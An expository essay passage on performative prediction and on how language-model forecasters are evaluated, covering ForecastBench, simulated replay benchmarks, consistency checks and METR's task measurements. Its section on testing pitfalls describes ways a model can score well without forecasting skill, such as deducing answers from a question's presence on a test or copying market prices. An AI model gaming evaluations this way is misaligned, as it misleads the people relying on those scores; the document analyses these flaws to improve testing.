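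*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable predictor can even be the one with the highest loss. If we change the example so that q = 0.1 + 0.8p, the only self-confirming forecast is 0.5, and its loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 each have a loss of only 0.10.

There may also be several self-confirming forecasts. Suppose depositors leave their money in a bank as long as the published probability that it will fail is below 50%, and withdraw it otherwise. If the bank fails with probability 5% when they leave their money in and 95% when they withdraw it, then 5% and 95% are both self-confirming, because publishing either one makes it the true probability. In Oakes's example, where the chance of rain jumps in response to the forecast, no forecast confirms itself.

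Retraining can fail to find a stable forecast even when one exists. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam, so that a forecast of p leads to a jam with probability 1 − p. If the app forecasts 0.2, jams occur 80% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast to 0.8. Jams then occur 20% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast back to 0.2. The forecast keeps alternating and never reaches the stable value, 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictor and the loss is suitably curved. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal predictors are close together.

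People can check stability by using the predictor, collecting the outcomes that follow and seeing whether another predictor would have done better on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, lists this as a reason to prefer stability. Optimality is a claim about what would have happened if the bank had used other predictors, which *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls inherently counterfactual. The bank can test this only by trying other predictors or by assuming it knows how people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that methods with low regret reach a generalised form of stability without any such assumption.

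Outcome indistinguishability can also be achieved when predictions affect outcomes, but it guarantees less. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that influence the outcomes and still match them so closely that no efficient test can distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. The bank's forecast of 0.4 passes such tests, but they can't detect that the forecast caused half of the defaults.

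### The next word

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "once upon a", we can count how often "time" follows in a large collection of texts. But Collina and colleagues point out that no two existing texts begin with the same fifty pages, so after fifty pages of a novel there is nothing to count. Much shorter passages have the same problem, because if every word had only ten plausible successors, there would still be 10²⁰ possible passages of twenty words.

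Suppose the fifty pages end with "the dog", the model gives "slept" a probability of 30%, and the novel continues with "slept". The reader sees only one continuation, so there is no observed frequency to compare with the 30%. To produce one, the author would have to write the next sentence many times without remembering earlier attempts. A researcher could ask a hundred readers to guess the next word, but that would measure readers' guesses, much as doctors' labels measure doctors' opinions.

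In another respect, language models are an unusually easy case, because outcomes arrive at once and in enormous numbers. Luck can hide the difference between two election forecasters for centuries, but it averages out over a few million words. If one model has a lower log loss than another on the same fresh text, it is almost certainly closer, on average, to whatever distribution the text came from. The log loss doesn't show how close. An average of 2 means that the model typically gave the actual word a probability of about 14%, but we can't tell how much of that loss is due to the model's ignorance and how much to the author's freedom to choose other words.

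When the model writes text by picking each word at random according to its own probabilities, words to which it gives 30% will appear about 30% of the time. Its predictions are therefore perfectly calibrated for the text it produces, even if that text is gibberish. The model is a stable predictor in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but it can be stable without its probabilities fitting anyone else's text.

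### Testing forecasts of real events

People also ask language models for the probability of an election result or a war. The cleanest test is to collect forecasts before the event and wait for the outcome, but this can take years. Researchers therefore often ask about events that have already happened and try to keep the model from knowing the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tests go wrong.

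Sometimes a model can deduce the answer to a question just from the fact that it is on the test. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because the examiner already has an answer and it could not yet be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting in similar ways.

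Search engines also leak information. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date gained its political meaning only in 2021. The models' stated cutoff dates are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year when the prompt gave its cutoff as November. Paleka and colleagues add that the model may have guessed the date, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

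Other faults would remain even if nothing leaked. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. A model that copies the price will match human forecasters without any forecasting ability of its own. According to Paleka and colleagues, ForecastBench scored unresolved questions against the crowd's forecast, so the price was used in place of the outcome, as cost was used in place of health need.

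Leaderboards can also reward gambling. Suppose twenty questions all depend on which of two parties wins an election, and each party has an even chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time has a squared loss of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty has a loss of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. But if ten forecasters gamble independently, there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one gets a perfect score and tops the list.

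Average squared loss has another weakness when the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the events have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but can only give the base rate for the others has an average loss of 0.125. A forecaster who can only give the base rate for the 5% events but lowers the loss on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 has an average loss of about 0.10 and looks better.

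Finally, the recorded outcomes may be wrong. If 2% of them are, an event with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time. A forecaster who says 3% then has a lower expected log loss than one who says 1%, so log loss no longer favors the true probability, even though it is a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Level with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids leaked answers by asking only about events whose outcomes are still unknown. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The leading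 system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecast on market questions.

A separate contest had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points.

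AI systems therefore now forecast about as well as the best people, but both comparisons are relative. The superforecasters in ForecastBench last gave predictions in 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explained that the superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

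*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had been shown. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none beat the price by more than luck could explain given how many were tested.

Humans and machines can also be wrong together. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and machine forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI solved one of these famous mathematics problems in September. A single surprise can't refute a 5% forecast, but Alexander says the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

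### Worlds that can run again

Forecasters in the real world see only one history, but Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, use computer simulations that they can replay. They run a simulated city to a certain year, save it, describe it in a written report and ask language models about its future. Then they run the saved city forward 1,000 times with different random numbers and count how often each event happens. This gives each event's probability q to within about three percentage points.

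The score for a forecast f is then (f − q)², without the noise of a single outcome. If q is 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 immediately scores worse than one of 0.6, whereas telling them apart in the real world takes hundreds of events. All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% when the average probability was 1.5%.

Replaying a simulation also shows outcomes that can't be observed in the real world. Lee and colleagues ran a simulated epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign, so they could score forecasts of the campaign's effects. Alexander explains why ordinary records don't answer such questions. If a party tends to win when the economy is already bad, a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the victory caused it.

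The reference class problem remains even in a simulation whose rules and variables are all known, because q depends on which of them are held fixed. If the random numbers are fixed too, the simulation is deterministic and every probability is 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues fix everything except the random numbers, while the models see only the report, and they acknowledge that part of the measured error may come from this gap. Suppose a report fits two equally likely states of the city, one with q = 0.2 and the other with q = 0.6. The best possible forecast from the report is 0.4, and it gets a penalty of 0.04 in either case.

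### Checking answers against each other

When questions won't resolve for years, a tester can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses ten such checks. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add to 1. Another tests conditional forecasts. If a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning, and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, it should give a 20% chance that the party wins and cuts taxes.

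To measure a violation, they calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the forecasts, an idea that goes back to de Finetti's coherence. For forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, this comes to

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The measure is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

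A failed consistency check proves that a prediction is wrong, and it can do so today even for a question about 2028. The true probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. If a model gives 0.5 and 0.6, at least one of these numbers is wrong by 0.05 or more, although nobody knows which.

Passing the checks proves much less, because forecasts can be coherent and still far from the truth. Anyone who assigns probabilities to all possible futures, however absurdly, can derive answers that pass all ten checks as long as those probabilities add up to 1. If an event's true probability is 70%, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance that it happens and a 32% chance that it doesn't fails a strict check, while one who gives 10% and 90% passes.

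Consistency could still be useful evidence of accuracy. Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested in 2024, more consistent forecasters tended to have lower squared loss on questions with known answers. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to be more consistent. It improved on the checks it was adjusted for but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to accompany forecasting skill in models that nobody has tuned for it, but to be a poor target for tuning. The group has also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when it will be possible to test whether the correlation holds for distant events.

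### Tasks with checkable answers

People who measure AI progress also depend on outcomes that somebody can verify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that this progress is also becoming harder to measure.

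Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to training on problems with checkable answers. A computer can check a program by running it, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff had to judge the designs themselves, and they considered none useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is unclear how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that people must judge, so a forecast of AI progress may come true on every checkable task and still leave people disagreeing about whether it was right.
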